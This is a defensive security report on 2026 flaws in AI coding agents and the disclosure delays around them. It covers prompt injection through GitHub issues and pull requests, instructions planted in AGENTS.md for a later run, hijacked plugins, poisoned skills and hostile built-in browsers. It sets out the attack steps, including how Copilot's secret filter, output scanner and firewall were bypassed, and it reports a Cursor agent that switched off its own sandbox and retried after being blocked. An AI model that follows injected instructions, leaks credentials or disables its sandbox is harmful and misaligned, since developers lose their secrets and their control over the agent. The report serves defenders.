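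Google addressed both the launch flaw and the tool list in its April advisory on headless mode, which was rated 10.0, the highest possible score. The fixes are in Gemini CLI 0.39.1 and version 0.1.22 of its GitHub action, run-gemini-cli. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, describes the new trust model as a breaking change that can stop existing workflows from working. Meged preferred Google's approach to Anthropic's because Google named the structural problem.

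The advisory had no CVE number. Google Cloud published the number separately and linked back to the advisory, so a tracker needs to join the two entries.

### Codex: instructions left for the next run

A workflow in OpenAI's repository could run Codex twice in one job, using the same copy of the project's files both times. It started the second run if the first run's output wasn't valid JSON.

An attacker could pass instructions from one run to the next. Text in an issue could lead the first run to write an `AGENTS.md` file. When the JSON check failed, the second run started and loaded the file as standing instructions. Codex's sandbox protected a list of paths but didn't prevent this write. According to Witts, the second run also had more privileges than the first.

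According to Novee, OpenAI says the sandbox worked as documented. OpenAI issued no CVE, in line with its policy of not assigning them for misconfigurations, and released no new version of Codex. It did change its own workflow, so that the two runs now happen in separate jobs, with a read-only sandbox and without administrator rights. In its guidance, OpenAI now describes instruction files in a repository as part of the "untrusted input surface" and recommends running Codex as the last step of a job, so that no later step picks up a file Codex has left behind.

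These changes protect OpenAI's repository. Underhill notes that a company running Codex twice over the same files is still exposed. Updating Codex won't help because the flaw is in the company's own workflow file.

The security company BeyondTrust reported another way to obtain a Codex credential, in which a branch name could expose the GitHub token that Codex uses. Whoever creates a branch chooses its name, and Git allows characters that have special meaning in a shell, such as semicolons. If software puts the name into a shell command without proper quoting, the shell can run part of the name as a command. Like Google's launch flaw, this attack does not depend on what a model does. Any workflow that puts a branch name or issue title into a command this way has the same weakness.

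### Comment and Control: three attacks without a CVE

Four months before Meged's talk, the security engineer Aonan Guan stole credentials from three agents, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. Their technique, which they called "Comment and Control", uses GitHub both to deliver the instructions and to return the stolen data.

The simplest attack was on Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic action that looks for vulnerabilities in pull requests. The action copied the pull request's title into the model's prompt. Guan put instructions to run shell commands in a title, and the action posted the results as a comment that listed an Anthropic API key and a GitHub token among the security "findings". The three attacked Google's Gemini CLI action by adding a fake section of "trusted" content to an issue, and the agent posted its API key in a public comment.

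GitHub's Copilot agent had stronger defences. It filtered secrets out of the environment, scanned output for anything that looked like a credential, and restricted network access. Guan got past all three, as Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes:

1. The attacker hides instructions in an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't display but the agent reads. A user who sees only the visible text assigns the issue to Copilot.
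2. The agent lists the running processes along with their environments. GitHub had filtered the secrets from the shell but not from the process that started it.
3. The agent encodes the secrets so that the scanner doesn't recognise them.
4. It pushes them to the repository as an ordinary commit, which the firewall permits.

The second step exploits the gap that Meged found in Gemini CLI and Microsoft found in Claude Code. Three vendors hid secrets from the agent's commands but left them in another process on the runner. Projects therefore shouldn't rely on environment filtering to protect a valuable key stored there.

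All three companies confirmed the flaws and paid bounties, and Anthropic rated its own flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10. None had published an advisory or assigned a CVE when Highload's *Дослідники легко зламали агентів, підключених до GitHub Actions. Компанії не афішують проблему* covered the research in April 2026. SecurityV0 (2026) also recorded no CVEs on 22 April. Anyone relying on CVE alerts would therefore have missed these flaws. Guan said that some users were still running vulnerable versions and might never find out.

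GitHub at first called the Copilot finding a known architectural limitation. Its March 2026 plans for Actions include secrets with a narrower scope and a firewall for outgoing traffic. Both would help with any agent, though the firewall would still have to let the agent reach GitHub, as Guan's last step shows.

### Checks for one's own workflows

The first step is to find every workflow that starts an agent, including those in old or little-used repositories. Searching the `.github/workflows` folders for the names of the vendors' actions and command-line programs will find most of them. Each workflow needs the following checks.

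**Who can trigger it.** The `on:` section lists the events that start a workflow. When an outsider's pull request from a fork (a personal copy of the project) starts a workflow through the ordinary `pull_request` event, GitHub withholds secrets. It doesn't withhold them for new issues, comments or the `pull_request_target` event, so those need the closest review. Cyber Security News' *Researchers Hack Google’s Gemini CLI Through Prompt Injections in GitHub Actions* lists two settings that let anyone trigger an agent, `allowed_non_write_users: "*"` for Claude and `allow-users: "*"` for Codex. Lists of permitted bots also need checking. In a test in Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, an action refused to run for an ordinary user but ran when Dependabot, GitHub's update bot, appeared as the author.

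Letting only trusted staff trigger the agent isn't enough by itself. Tenable's attack and the one on Copilot both relied on a legitimate user starting the agent on hostile content.

The agent should hold only the secrets it needs. It needs a key for its model, which should be separate from the company's other keys and have a spending limit. Most other secrets can be removed. The workflow's `permissions:` section should give the GitHub token read access unless the task requires more. Cline's attackers could not have used a token that only reads issues to release a package. The section should include `id-token: write`, which allows a job to request OIDC tokens, only if the workflow can't run without it. Publishing tokens belong in a separate workflow that no outsider's text can reach.

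Meged advises tracing everything the agent can influence to the next step that uses it. A public comment can expose a secret, and another run can treat a file as instructions. An agent that sorts issues could be limited to returning one label from a fixed list, which a second job without a model would check and apply. An attacker could then do little more than mislabel an issue. If the agent has to edit files, it should run last in its job, and later jobs should start from a fresh copy of the repository.

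The action and the agent inside it have separate version numbers, so both need checking. The table gives the lowest versions that contain the fixes described above.

| Component | Lowest safe version | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| claude-code-action | 1.0.94 | RyotaK's trigger bypass and Tenable's MCP flaw |
| Claude Code | 2.1.163 | CVE-2026-54316 and the file-reading flaw |
| run-gemini-cli | 0.1.22 | CVE-2026-12537 and the unenforced tool list |
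| Gemini CLI | 0.39.1 | CVE-2026-12537 and the unenforced tool list |
| Codex | None | The workflow file itself has to change |

Meged's first Claude Code route, through `git push`, has no published fixed version. Witts reports that the vendors have patched everything, but a project that copied Anthropic's workflow before Anthropic removed Bash from it may still give the agent access to Bash. Maintainers can check by comparing their copy with Anthropic's current file.

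Container images need checking too, because they may include an agent nobody chose to install. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* lists OpenShift Dev Spaces, a product for running development environments, as shipping Claude Code 2.1.138 and marks the fix as deferred.

If a workflow ran one of the vulnerable versions on text from strangers, its owner should replace every secret that the runner held. The owner should do this even if the logs look clean, because the Hugging Face route left no trace in them.

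## Attacks through plugins, packages and built-in browsers

Developers add other people's code and instructions to their coding agents, often as plugins that bundle skills, MCP servers and hooks. The harness runs the servers and hooks, while the text of a skill's main file, `SKILL.md`, becomes part of the model's instructions (Red Hat, 2026). An attacker who changes any of these reaches users who already trust the plugin.

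Developers usually get plugins from a marketplace, a catalogue that lists each plugin's address, often a Git repository. The repository's owner can change the code after the marketplace has reviewed it, so the marketplace can pin the plugin to a commit, one exact snapshot of the repository. Git identifies each commit by a 40-character hash calculated from its contents, so different code has a different hash. As long as the agent installs the pinned commit, users get the code that the marketplace reviewed.

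### Plugin4Shell: a branch named after a commit

In May 2026, Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman of the security company AIR found that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI never checked whether they had installed the pinned commit. AIR told the vendors in June and published the flaw on 17 September as Plugin4Shell.

The attacker must control the plugin's repository, either as its author or by taking over the author's account. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes how the attack works against the first three agents:

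1. The marketplace reviews a harmless plugin and pins its commit.
2. The attacker adds a branch (a named line of development) containing malicious code and uses the pinned hash as the branch's name.
3. The attacker makes this the default branch, the one Git sets up on any machine that downloads the repository.
4. The agent downloads the repository and tells Git to check out the hash, which means putting that version's files in the working folder. The name matches both a branch and a commit, and Git picks the branch.
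5. The command succeeds, so the agent reports a clean install of the pinned commit.

Gemini CLI had a different weakness. It fetched the right commit and then checked out `FETCH_HEAD`, Git's name for whatever it fetched last. If the repository's default branch was also called `FETCH_HEAD`, Git checked out that branch instead of the fetched commit.

One more line of code prevents both versions. After the checkout, the agent gets the hash of the checked-out commit from Git and stops if it differs from the pin. This works because an attacker who names a branch after the pinned commit still can't give different code the same hash.

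AIR calls this a zero-click attack because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. The attacker could publish a useful plugin, wait until people installed it, and send the marketplace a harmless update. Once the marketplace pinned the new hash, the attacker would create the branch, and the agents would install the malicious code at their next update.

Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* reports that a test plugin from AIR's earlier research spread to more than 26,000 agents. In a separate study, AIR found 925 skills, used by 134,000 agents, that someone had hijacked from their original maintainers. AIR sells its own plugin marketplace, but two vendors changed their products in response to its report, so the flaw was real.

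The attack also depends on where the plugin is hosted. GitHub rejects branch names that look like a commit hash. Bitbucket accepts them, and so by default does Git's own software, which companies use to run private servers. GitHub's rule may not protect Gemini CLI users, since `FETCH_HEAD` doesn't look like a hash.

### Two fixes, one dispute and one retired product

| Agent | Fixed version | What the vendor has said |
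|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released 16 June | Confirmed the fix to AIR; the release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | Lists "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts" in the changelog |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | GitHub blocks hash-like names on its own platform |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google has deprecated it and recommends Antigravity |

GitHub's reply covers only plugins hosted on GitHub. According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, the researchers answered that Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere. GitHub's instructions for Copilot CLI confirm this, since they include a command for adding a marketplace from gitlab.com.

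Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) reports that Copilot's changelog had no entry about verifying the installed commit as of 27 September. Copilot 1.1.29, from 13 October, fixed an unrelated browser flaw. Until GitHub announces a check on the installed commit, defenders should assume that Copilot is still vulnerable.

Gemini CLI users can't fix this flaw by updating. Version 0.39.1, which fixed the pipeline flaws, leaves it in place. Antigravity avoids the attack because it doesn't pin plugins, but that presumably also lets a plugin's owner change the code after review without having to bypass anything.

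As of 18 September, the flaw had no CVE and none of the vendors had published an advisory, so scanners would not have flagged it. Even someone who read all of Claude Code's release notes would have missed the fix.

The commands `claude --version` and `codex --version` show whether a machine has the fix. For the other two agents, the defender has to check the plugins:

- **Find out where each plugin is hosted.** `copilot plugin list` shows what is installed, and the marketplace's catalogue gives the addresses. Plugins on Bitbucket or a private server need the closest look.
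- **List the branches of each plugin's repository.** A branch named `FETCH_HEAD` or with a 40-character hash is a strong sign of an attack. An attacker can delete the branch afterwards, so not finding one proves little.
- **Compare the installed commit with the pin.** If the plugin's folder still contains its Git data, `git rev-parse HEAD` prints the hash.

Sakis (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, also suggests trying to create a branch with such a name on one's own Git server to see whether it is allowed. Sakis recommends turning off automatic plugin updates where possible. A manual update is just as vulnerable, but the attacker has to wait for the user to start one. Turning off automatic updates also delays genuine fixes. A later section covers this trade-off, along with the tampered Claude Code extension of October 2026.

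Companies can reduce the number of repositories they have to watch. Since May 2026, administrators have been able to define the plugin marketplaces for their Copilot CLI users, according to GitHub (2026), and users can't redirect a marketplace their organisation manages.

### Code that a pin doesn't cover

A plugin's pin covers only the files in its repository. Red Hat points out that if one of those files contains the address of a remote MCP server, the server's operator can change what the server returns without a commit or a review.

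An MCP server that runs locally can change too. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes how James Lagermann of the network security company Corelight found this on a workstation in the company's lab. The server's configuration named one exact release, but over five weeks that release ran with 15 different sets of dependencies (the packages it needs to work), and 23 of its 69 packages changed version.

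The server started through uvx, a launcher that downloads a Python program and runs it. The launcher installed the right release but ignored the project's lock file, which lists an exact version and hash for every dependency. Each time it rebuilt the installation, it fetched the current version of each dependency, so it could install a hijacked package even if that package was online for only an hour.

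Corelight reviewed 35 MCP servers, and the recommended installation for 23 of them had a similar weakness. It then froze five servers by installing each one once from a lock file and starting it directly. Over two weeks and 457 starts, no package changed. But freezing also blocks security fixes, so someone has to review frozen servers regularly. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have downloaded that day.

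To find servers with this problem, a defender can search the MCP configuration files for `uvx`, `npx` (its JavaScript equivalent) and the word "latest".

### Poisoned skills

Even a correctly pinned skill is dangerous if it was malicious when the marketplace reviewed it. Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, tested skills that hide malicious code in their documentation's examples and configuration templates, without ever asking the model to do anything harmful. A model often copies such examples into its own code, which the agent then runs. An example might upload a private file, label this as routine telemetry, and suppress any error message that would reveal it.

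Qu and colleagues tested 1,070 poisoned skills, generated automatically from 81 examples. They ran them in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and the open-source agent OpenHands, pairing the agents with five models in eight combinations. Between 11.6% and 33.5% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the combination. In the best-defended combination, attacks that openly instructed the agent to do something harmful never succeeded.

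These rates apply only once the poisoned skill is in the model's input, so they overstate the risk of choosing a skill at random. But publishing a skill is easy. SkillsMP, a public marketplace, hosted more than 631,000 skills and required no security review.

When Qu and colleagues removed the harness's protections, one model carried out 11.3 times as many attacks, while another model's rate hardly changed. They reported their findings to the makers of all four agents, which led to four confirmed security issues and two deployed fixes.

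Static analysis, which inspects code without running it, caught 90.7% of the attacks in the study, and only 2.5% got past both the analysis and the model's safety training. Red Hat calls `SKILL.md` files the one part of a plugin with no automated defence, which is too pessimistic about malicious code. Scanners may do worse on hostile instructions in ordinary prose, which is the case Red Hat describes.

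Defenders should scan each skill before installing it and again after every update. Human reviewers should read a skill's code examples as carefully as its instructions, looking for uploads to unfamiliar addresses and code that hides errors. A sandbox without network access would stop an upload the reviewers missed.

### Setup instructions that install the wrong package

Ordinary project documentation can also lead an agent to install malicious code. A README typically lists the packages a project needs, and installing a package can run its author's code. A developer might notice a misspelled name or an unfamiliar server before running the install command, but doesn't get that chance when an agent runs commands without approval.

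In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) created twelve scenarios in which only the setup files were hostile. They tested nine combinations of four harnesses (Claude Code, Codex, Copilot CLI and Cursor) and seven models. Each agent got the same request to set up a newly cloned project, with no mention of security. Most scenarios ran ten times per combination, and some ran 30 times across ten different packages. An attack counted as caught only if the agent avoided or flagged it before installing anything.

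Agents noticed bad names much more often than bad sources:

| Attack | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling | `tranformers` for `transformers` | Caught in nearly every run |
| Plausible spelling | `azurecore` for `azure-core` | Depended on the harness and model |
| Untrusted source | A package server that the attacker runs | Missed almost everywhere |
| Old version | A release with a known vulnerability | Missed almost everywhere |
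| Changed configuration | A build file that redirects the installer | Missed almost everywhere |

Bagmar and Saraf found that the same model could catch an attack in one harness and miss it in another. When the hostile package server was on the local machine, a model caught the attack in all 10 runs with one harness but in only 9 of 30 with another. When the server was external, the model caught the attack in none of 10 runs with the first harness and in all 10 with the second. A company therefore can't assume that a model that did well in one product will do well in another.

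Adding security advice to the prompt helped only with the problem the advice covered. For example, a prompt about versions raised the detection of vulnerable releases from 2 of 10 runs to all 10. An automatic check before installation caught most of the remaining problems. It compared names, sources and versions with known good ones, without relying on the model's judgement.

Defenders can add such a check as a hook, or at least search a new project's files for `--extra-index-url`, which adds a second package server, and `PIP_CONFIG_FILE`, which can redirect the Python installer. Finding either one doesn't prove an attack. A GitHub search found `--extra-index-url` in more than 5,500 README files, many of them presumably legitimate. Keeping a list of approved package servers and having the sandbox block all others is more practical.

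### EMBRACE: browsers that trust the page

Many coding tools now include a browser so the user can preview a web project or the agent can read a page. In October 2026, Gal Weizman of Forever Security described a set of flaws, called EMBRACE, in the browsers of five products. An ordinary browser stops web pages from running commands on the computer, local files from reading other files, and pages from choosing the address that the browser displays. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* reports that each product broke one of these rules.

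| Product | What a hostile page could do | Status on 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Read any file on the disk | No fix; no reply from OpenAI since 27 July |
| VS Code | Read any file on the disk | No fix; Microsoft declined the report |
| Claude Desktop | Read any file on the disk | Not among the flaws still open; Anthropic declined Forever's report |
| Cursor | Lead the agent to run a command | Fixed on 1 October |
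| GitHub Copilot | Display a false address | Fixed in version 1.1.29 on 13 October |

The file-reading attack starts with a project that looks like a financial report. The developer asks the agent to follow the README, the agent offers a link to an HTML file in the project, and the developer clicks it. VS Code and Claude Desktop let such a page read only its project folder, but they didn't apply that limit to web workers, which are background scripts a page can start. Codex had no folder limit. On a Mac, the page could find files to steal using the hidden index files that the system leaves in folders the user has opened. In Forever's test, the page collected SSH keys, npm tokens and `.env` files and sent them out.

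Anthropic and Microsoft both declined the report because the user had accepted the trust prompt. But Anthropic accepted a report that another company, Noma Security, filed one day after Forever's. Weizman argues that the prompt gives no protection here, because an agent is useless in a project that the user doesn't trust.

In one attack on Cursor, a web page showed a "Start setup" button with a hidden command behind it. The agent read the command and asked to run it, and the user only had to press Enter. When the sandbox blocked the command, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page had told it to. The attack didn't work every time. But a sandbox that the agent can turn off gives little protection against a hijacked agent, so administrators should lock that setting wherever the product allows it.

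In Copilot, Forever's page displayed a fake sign-in form under GitHub's real login address. Anyone who entered a password in Copilot's browser before version 1.1.29 should check that the page was genuine or change the password.

For Codex and VS Code, Weizman recommends getting the list of trusted projects from each machine's configuration file and searching those projects' HTML files for the pattern in Forever's write-up. Searching only for web workers would miss attacks on Codex, which don't need them. Until both products have a fix, developers can open a project's HTML files in an ordinary browser instead of clicking the agent's link.

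### Docker Sandboxes: a stolen key without an escape

Docker Sandboxes runs each agent in a small virtual machine, which separates it from the developer's files more strictly than a container does. The agent's passwords and API keys stay outside the virtual machine. When the agent contacts a service such as Anthropic's, a proxy on the developer's computer adds the key to the request. Hostile code in the virtual machine can therefore use the service but should never be able to read the key.

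Developers can also install kits, which package an agent with its settings and restrictions, as Help Net Security's *Docker introduces OCI-based Kits to package agents and their guardrails* (2026) describes. Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found that an update to someone else's kit could get the proxy to send a key to an attacker. IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务* explains the sequence:

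1. The developer approves a kit, and Docker records which domains may receive the key.
2. The kit's author, or someone who has taken over the kit, releases an update that replaces the domain with the attacker's server.
3. On the next run, Docker checks only that the developer once approved the service. It doesn't compare the new domain with the recorded one.
4. The proxy adds the real key to a request and sends it to the attacker, without a prompt.

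The flaw, CVE-2026-136998, affected versions from 0.43.0 until Docker fixed it in 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026, according to PCQuest. Thirteen services shared the faulty code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. Kennedy demonstrated the attack with a test key for Anthropic, and there were no reports of widespread exploitation. A stolen model key mostly costs its owner money, but a stolen GitHub token could expose private source code.

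Docker's policy log is of limited use for finding past attacks, because it records such a request as an ordinary permitted connection, without recording that the proxy added a key. Defenders should look for permitted connections to domains that don't belong to the service, and compare the domains in each kit's current version with those they originally approved. If a kit's destination changed while the machine ran an affected version, they should replace the keys and check the accounts for unexplained charges or access to repositories.

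Version 0.55.0 doesn't isolate sandboxes completely from each other. By default, supported agents can read and change a shared store of skills on the host, according to Docker's documentation, as reported in @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃”*. A hijacked agent could poison a skill there that an agent in another sandbox would later load. Developers can turn off the shared store when they create a sandbox, which is sensible for any sandbox that will open an unfamiliar repository.

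## How long a disclosure takes to reach a defender

On 10 September 2025, Anthropic fixed a flaw in Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages, which accepted lookalike addresses as trusted sites. It published the advisory, CVE-2026-24052, on 3 February 2026. For those 146 days, a company that had pinned an older version had no advisory telling it to update. Vendors also need time to prepare a fix before this delay begins, and databases need time to add the advisory after it ends.

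### Thirteen disclosures and their dates

In the table, "public" means the first known advisory, CVE record or research post. "Database" means an entry in GitHub's or GitLab's advisory database, which scanners use to match packages. The last three columns are in days, and a dash marks a missing date or interval.

| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Public | Database | Report to fix | Fix to public | Public to database |
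|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Inspector, CVE-2025-49596 | 26 Mar 2025 | 13 Jun 2025 | – | – | 79 | – | – |
| Claude Code extensions, CVE-2025-52882 | – | 13 Jun 2025 | 23 Jun 2025 | 23 Jun 2025 | – | 10 | 0 |
| Claude Code, CVE-2025-66032 | – | 26 Aug 2025 | 3 Dec 2025 | 3 Dec 2025 | – | 99 | 0 |
| Claude Code, CVE-2026-24052 | – | 10 Sep 2025 | 3 Feb 2026 | – | – | 146 | – |
| Claude Code, CVE-2026-25723 | – | 26 Nov 2025 | 6 Feb 2026 | 6 Feb 2026 | – | 72 | 0 |
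| Claude Code, CVE-2026-54316 | – | 4 Jun 2026 | 17 Jun 2026 | – | – | 13 | – |
| Claude Code, CVE-2026-55607 | – | 4 Jun 2026 | 29 Jun 2026 | 24 Jul 2026 | – | 25 | 25 |
| Claude Code, Plugin4Shell | Jun 2026 | 16 Jun 2026 | 17 Sep 2026 | No CVE | – | 93 | – |
| Cursor, CVE-2026-50549 | 19 Feb 2026 | 2 Apr 2026 | 5 Jun 2026 | – | 42 | 64 | – |
| Google Antigravity, GhostApproval | 26 Feb 2026 | 22 May 2026 | 8 Jul 2026 | – | 85 | 47 | – |
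| Amazon Q Developer, CVE-2026-12958 | 5 Mar 2026 | 27 May 2026 | By 8 Jul 2026 | – | 83 | 42 at most | – |
| Windsurf, GhostApproval | 2 Mar 2026 | None by 8 Jul | 8 Jul 2026 | – | – | – | – |
| Augment, GhostApproval | 12 Feb 2026 | None by 8 Jul | 8 Jul 2026 | – | – | – | – |

Four rows have exact dates for both the report and the fix. The median time between the two is 81 days, but four rows are too few to compare vendors. Some fixes are much faster. Cursor, for example, took three days to fix a flaw that let code run before the trust prompt. Claude Code's advisories usually omit the date of the report, so outsiders can't tell how long Anthropic took to fix a flaw.

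Wiz gave Windsurf and Augment more than four months, rather than the customary 90 days, and then published without a fix from either company.

Claude Code has no GhostApproval row because Anthropic rejected that report. One Forkast article nevertheless lists a fix, version 2.1.64, and an identifier, CVE-2026-39861. That CVE belongs to the separate sandbox flaw, which also involved symlinks. GCVE's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) dates its publication to 21 April, eleven weeks before Wiz's post. For a table like this, the vendor's advisory or the CVE record is a more reliable source of dates than news coverage.

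### Calculating Claude Code's disclosure lag

Most Claude Code advisories name the fixed version but not its release date, so calculating the disclosure lag, from fix to advisory, takes three steps. For CVE-2026-25723, the flaw involving `sed`:

1. The advisory of 6 February 2026 names 2.0.55 as the fixed version.
2. Anthropic's changelog dates version 2.0.55 to 26 November 2025.
3. From 26 November to 6 February is 4 days in November, 31 in December, 31 in January and 6 in February, which makes 72.

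The same steps give 99 days for CVE-2025-66032. Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.93 on 26 August 2025, and the GitLab Advisory Database dates the advisory to 3 December. For CVE-2026-55607, a sandbox escape on Macs, Anthropic's release page *v2.1.163* is dated 4 June 2026, and OSV's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) dates the CVE record to 29 June, 25 days later. The advisory for CVE-2025-52882 gives the patch date, so there is no need to look it up.

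The changelog's dates can be a few days off. It dates version 1.0.24 to 16 June 2025, three days after the date in the advisory. Seven versions, from 1.0.28 to 1.0.34, have the same date, and 2.0.21 appears to have come out a day after 2.0.22. The command `npm view @anthropic-ai/claude-code time` prints the exact time each version appeared on npm.

vuln.today's *Claude Code* lists publication dates and, for many flaws, fixed versions, so it is possible to calculate more lags. Besides the six Claude Code CVEs in the table, eight others have complete dates, with lags of 21, 23, 23, 28, 41, 46, 48 and 65 days. The median of all 14 is 34.5 days, or about five weeks. vuln.today's descriptions are less reliable than its dates. Its entry for CVE-2026-24887 has the sentence "No patch is currently available", although Anthropic had released the fix 48 days before publishing the flaw.

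Anthropic published seven of the 14 advisories on two days, 3 and 6 February 2026, though it had released the fixes at various times between 10 September and 14 January. The delay between a fix and its advisory therefore seems to have depended more on when Anthropic prepared a batch of advisories than on how long users needed to update.

GitHub reserved the number for CVE-2026-25723 only a day before publication, so publishing the CVE record can have caused little of the delay. For CVE-2026-55607, by contrast, the number was reserved on 16 June, 12 days after the fix, and publication came 13 days later, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026).

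A single release can fix several flaws that the vendor publishes at different times. Version 1.0.111 fixed the trust-prompt flaw CVE-2025-59536, which Anthropic published after 23 days, and CVE-2026-24052, which it published after 146 days. Version 2.1.163 fixed CVE-2026-54316 and CVE-2026-55607. Anyone who installed it in response to the first advisory, on 17 June, was protected against the second flaw 12 days before Anthropic published it.

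Release notes are a poor substitute for an advisory because they can omit security fixes, so a defender can't conclude from them that a release is safe to skip. The notes for 1.0.93 list a shortcut for pasting images and a proxy setting but no security fix, and those for 2.0.55 and 2.1.163 also leave out the security fixes. Some notes announce one security fix but omit another in the same release. Those for 2.1.7 describe a flaw in wildcard permission rules but not CVE-2026-25724, which let an agent read forbidden files through a symlink.

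### CVE-2025-52882: ten days between fix and advisory

The shortest lag belongs to a flaw that any website could have exploited. Claude Code's editor extensions exchanged data with its terminal program through a WebSocket server, a small server on the developer's machine that keeps a connection open. As Datadog Security Labs' *CVE-2025-52882* (2025) explains, the server didn't check who was connecting. Browsers allow web pages to open WebSocket connections to the user's own machine, so an attack could go like this:

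1. The developer visits a hostile page, or an ordinary page with a hostile advertisement.
2. A script on the page tries one port number after another until the extension's server answers.
3. The script sends the server commands, for example to read a file.

The attack needed no malicious repository or prompt injection. In VS Code and editors based on it, the page could read any file the developer could, but it could run code only if the developer had a Jupyter notebook open and accepted a prompt. In JetBrains editors, it could get only selected text, a list of open files and syntax errors, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-52882* (2025), which rates the flaw at 9.3.

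Anthropic's fix made the extension require a secret token, which the terminal program reads from a local file. Claude Code updates itself and its extensions when it starts, so most regular users probably had the new version before the advisory appeared on 23 June. Anthropic also removed the vulnerable versions from the extension stores.

However, the update took effect only after a restart. A developer who had left the editor open since before 13 June could have still been running the old extension with the new one on disk. An inventory that reads the version from disk would have missed this.

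Datadog Security Labs also showed that someone could find the flaw by examining the fix. Anthropic doesn't make the source code of its patches easy to get, but anyone can download the old and new npm packages. Datadog's researchers made the compressed code readable, compared the versions and found the new token check. They knew from the advisory what to look for, so an attacker working in the ten days before the advisory would have needed more time.

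### Whether vendors should publish after the fix

The case for delaying an advisory is strongest in the first days after the fix is released. If the two came out together, attackers could start work while nearly every machine still ran the vulnerable version. A short delay lets automatic updates protect most users first.

Delayed disclosure harms teams that pin a version. They often pin for good reasons, such as testing each release before developers use it, but they can't speed up a security update they don't know about. An attacker who compares releases may know more about their risk than they do. As the vendor waits, fewer automatically updated machines still need the fix, but pinned machines stay exposed.

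This makes delays of 10 to 25 days reasonable and delays of 99 or 146 days hard to justify. A vendor might delay an advisory to avoid drawing attention to similar bugs it hasn't fixed yet. That is a real concern for Claude Code, whose command checks failed repeatedly in similar ways. But the delay would also leave customers on versions with a known flaw in order to hide flaws that attackers may never find. Anthropic hasn't given this or any other reason for its longest delays.

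Vendors could reduce the harm by marking every release that contains a security fix, without describing the flaw. Anthropic has sometimes come close to this, for example in the notes for 1.0.124, which mention only a "security vulnerability in Bash tool permission checks". From such a note, teams that pin a version can see that they need to update quickly, while attackers get only a rough idea of where to look. Until vendors do this consistently, a team that pins should assume that each newer release may contain an unannounced fix.

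### Sandbox engines that stay on old versions

A fix can also be delayed between two suppliers. Many products for running agents' code depend on an engine, the software that separates the code from the host machine. Another organisation often develops that engine. Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined five such products in May 2026 for *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026). For each engine, they compared the disclosure dates of its published CVEs with the dates of the fixed releases. They also checked which engine version each product installed by default and how long it had gone without an update.

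Three of the engines (runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor) had 24 published CVEs between them, and in 23 cases the fix came out on the same day as the advisory. Andronchik and Lokhmakov warn that this doesn't show how quickly the developers wrote the fixes, because under coordinated disclosure they choose to publish the fix and the advisory together.

Google's gVisor follows a pattern closer to Claude Code's. Its developers released the fixes for its four most recent CVEs between 165 and 458 days before disclosing the flaws, so users who installed every release already had the fixes at disclosure. Disclosure can also come before developers have found every copy of a bug. Two of these CVEs concerned weak random numbers, and in April 2026, long after the original fixes, gVisor's developers fixed the same weakness in five more places.

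The delays were much longer in some of the products that use these engines:

| Product | Engine | Engine version in the default installation |
|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Its own | Follows each release |
| microsandbox | libkrun | Updated every one to three months |
| Daytona | runc | Current, through Docker |
| E2B, self-hosted | Firecracker | Unchanged for 399 days |
| Arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor | Unchanged for at least 471 days |

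Arrakis had missed 12 releases of Cloud Hypervisor, including fixes for two serious flaws, one of which could let code escape from the virtual machine to the host. E2B's default engine lacked the fix for a similar flaw in Firecracker, even though that fix had been available for at least 44 days. Customers of E2B's hosted service can't see which engine version it runs.

How a product is installed also affects whether fixes reach its users. Daytona's instructions use Docker, which includes a current copy of runc. Someone who installs runc from Ubuntu 24.04's ordinary packages gets a version without the fixes for three flaws from November 2025, because Ubuntu judged the fixes too intrusive to add to its older version.

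Andronchik and Lokhmakov conclude that a product's policy for updating its engine affects users far more than how fast the engine's developers work. Their sample is small, and the versions may have changed since May. An administrator can install every update to a sandbox product and still run a year-old engine, so the inventory needs to include the engine's version as well as the product's.

### The queue at GitHub's advisory database

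After an advisory is published, many scanners and alerts still have to wait for GitHub's reviewers to tie it to a package. Early in 2026 the wait was short. GitHub's review of CVE-2026-25723 came 49 minutes after the NVD published it, according to OSV's timestamps. But in April, CVE-2026-39861 took about 18 hours to get from the CVE list to GitHub's database, according to OSV's *GHSA-vp62-r36r-9xqp* (2026).

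Then the queue grew. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Agents on the Patch Path*, downloaded all 35,774 reviewed advisories in GitHub's database on 23 September 2026. For each one, they measured the time from its first publication, in the project's own repository or in the NVD, to GitHub's review. Among advisories that began in a project's repository, as Claude Code's do, the median delay changed as follows:

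| Month in 2026 | Median delay in days |
|---|---|
| January | 0.4 |
| May | 5.7 |
| July | 29.3 |
| September | 41.4 |

The table groups advisories by the month they entered GitHub's database, so the September group includes many that projects had published in July or August. The study could count only advisories that GitHub had reviewed by 23 September, so the final delays for recent advisories may be longer than the table suggests.

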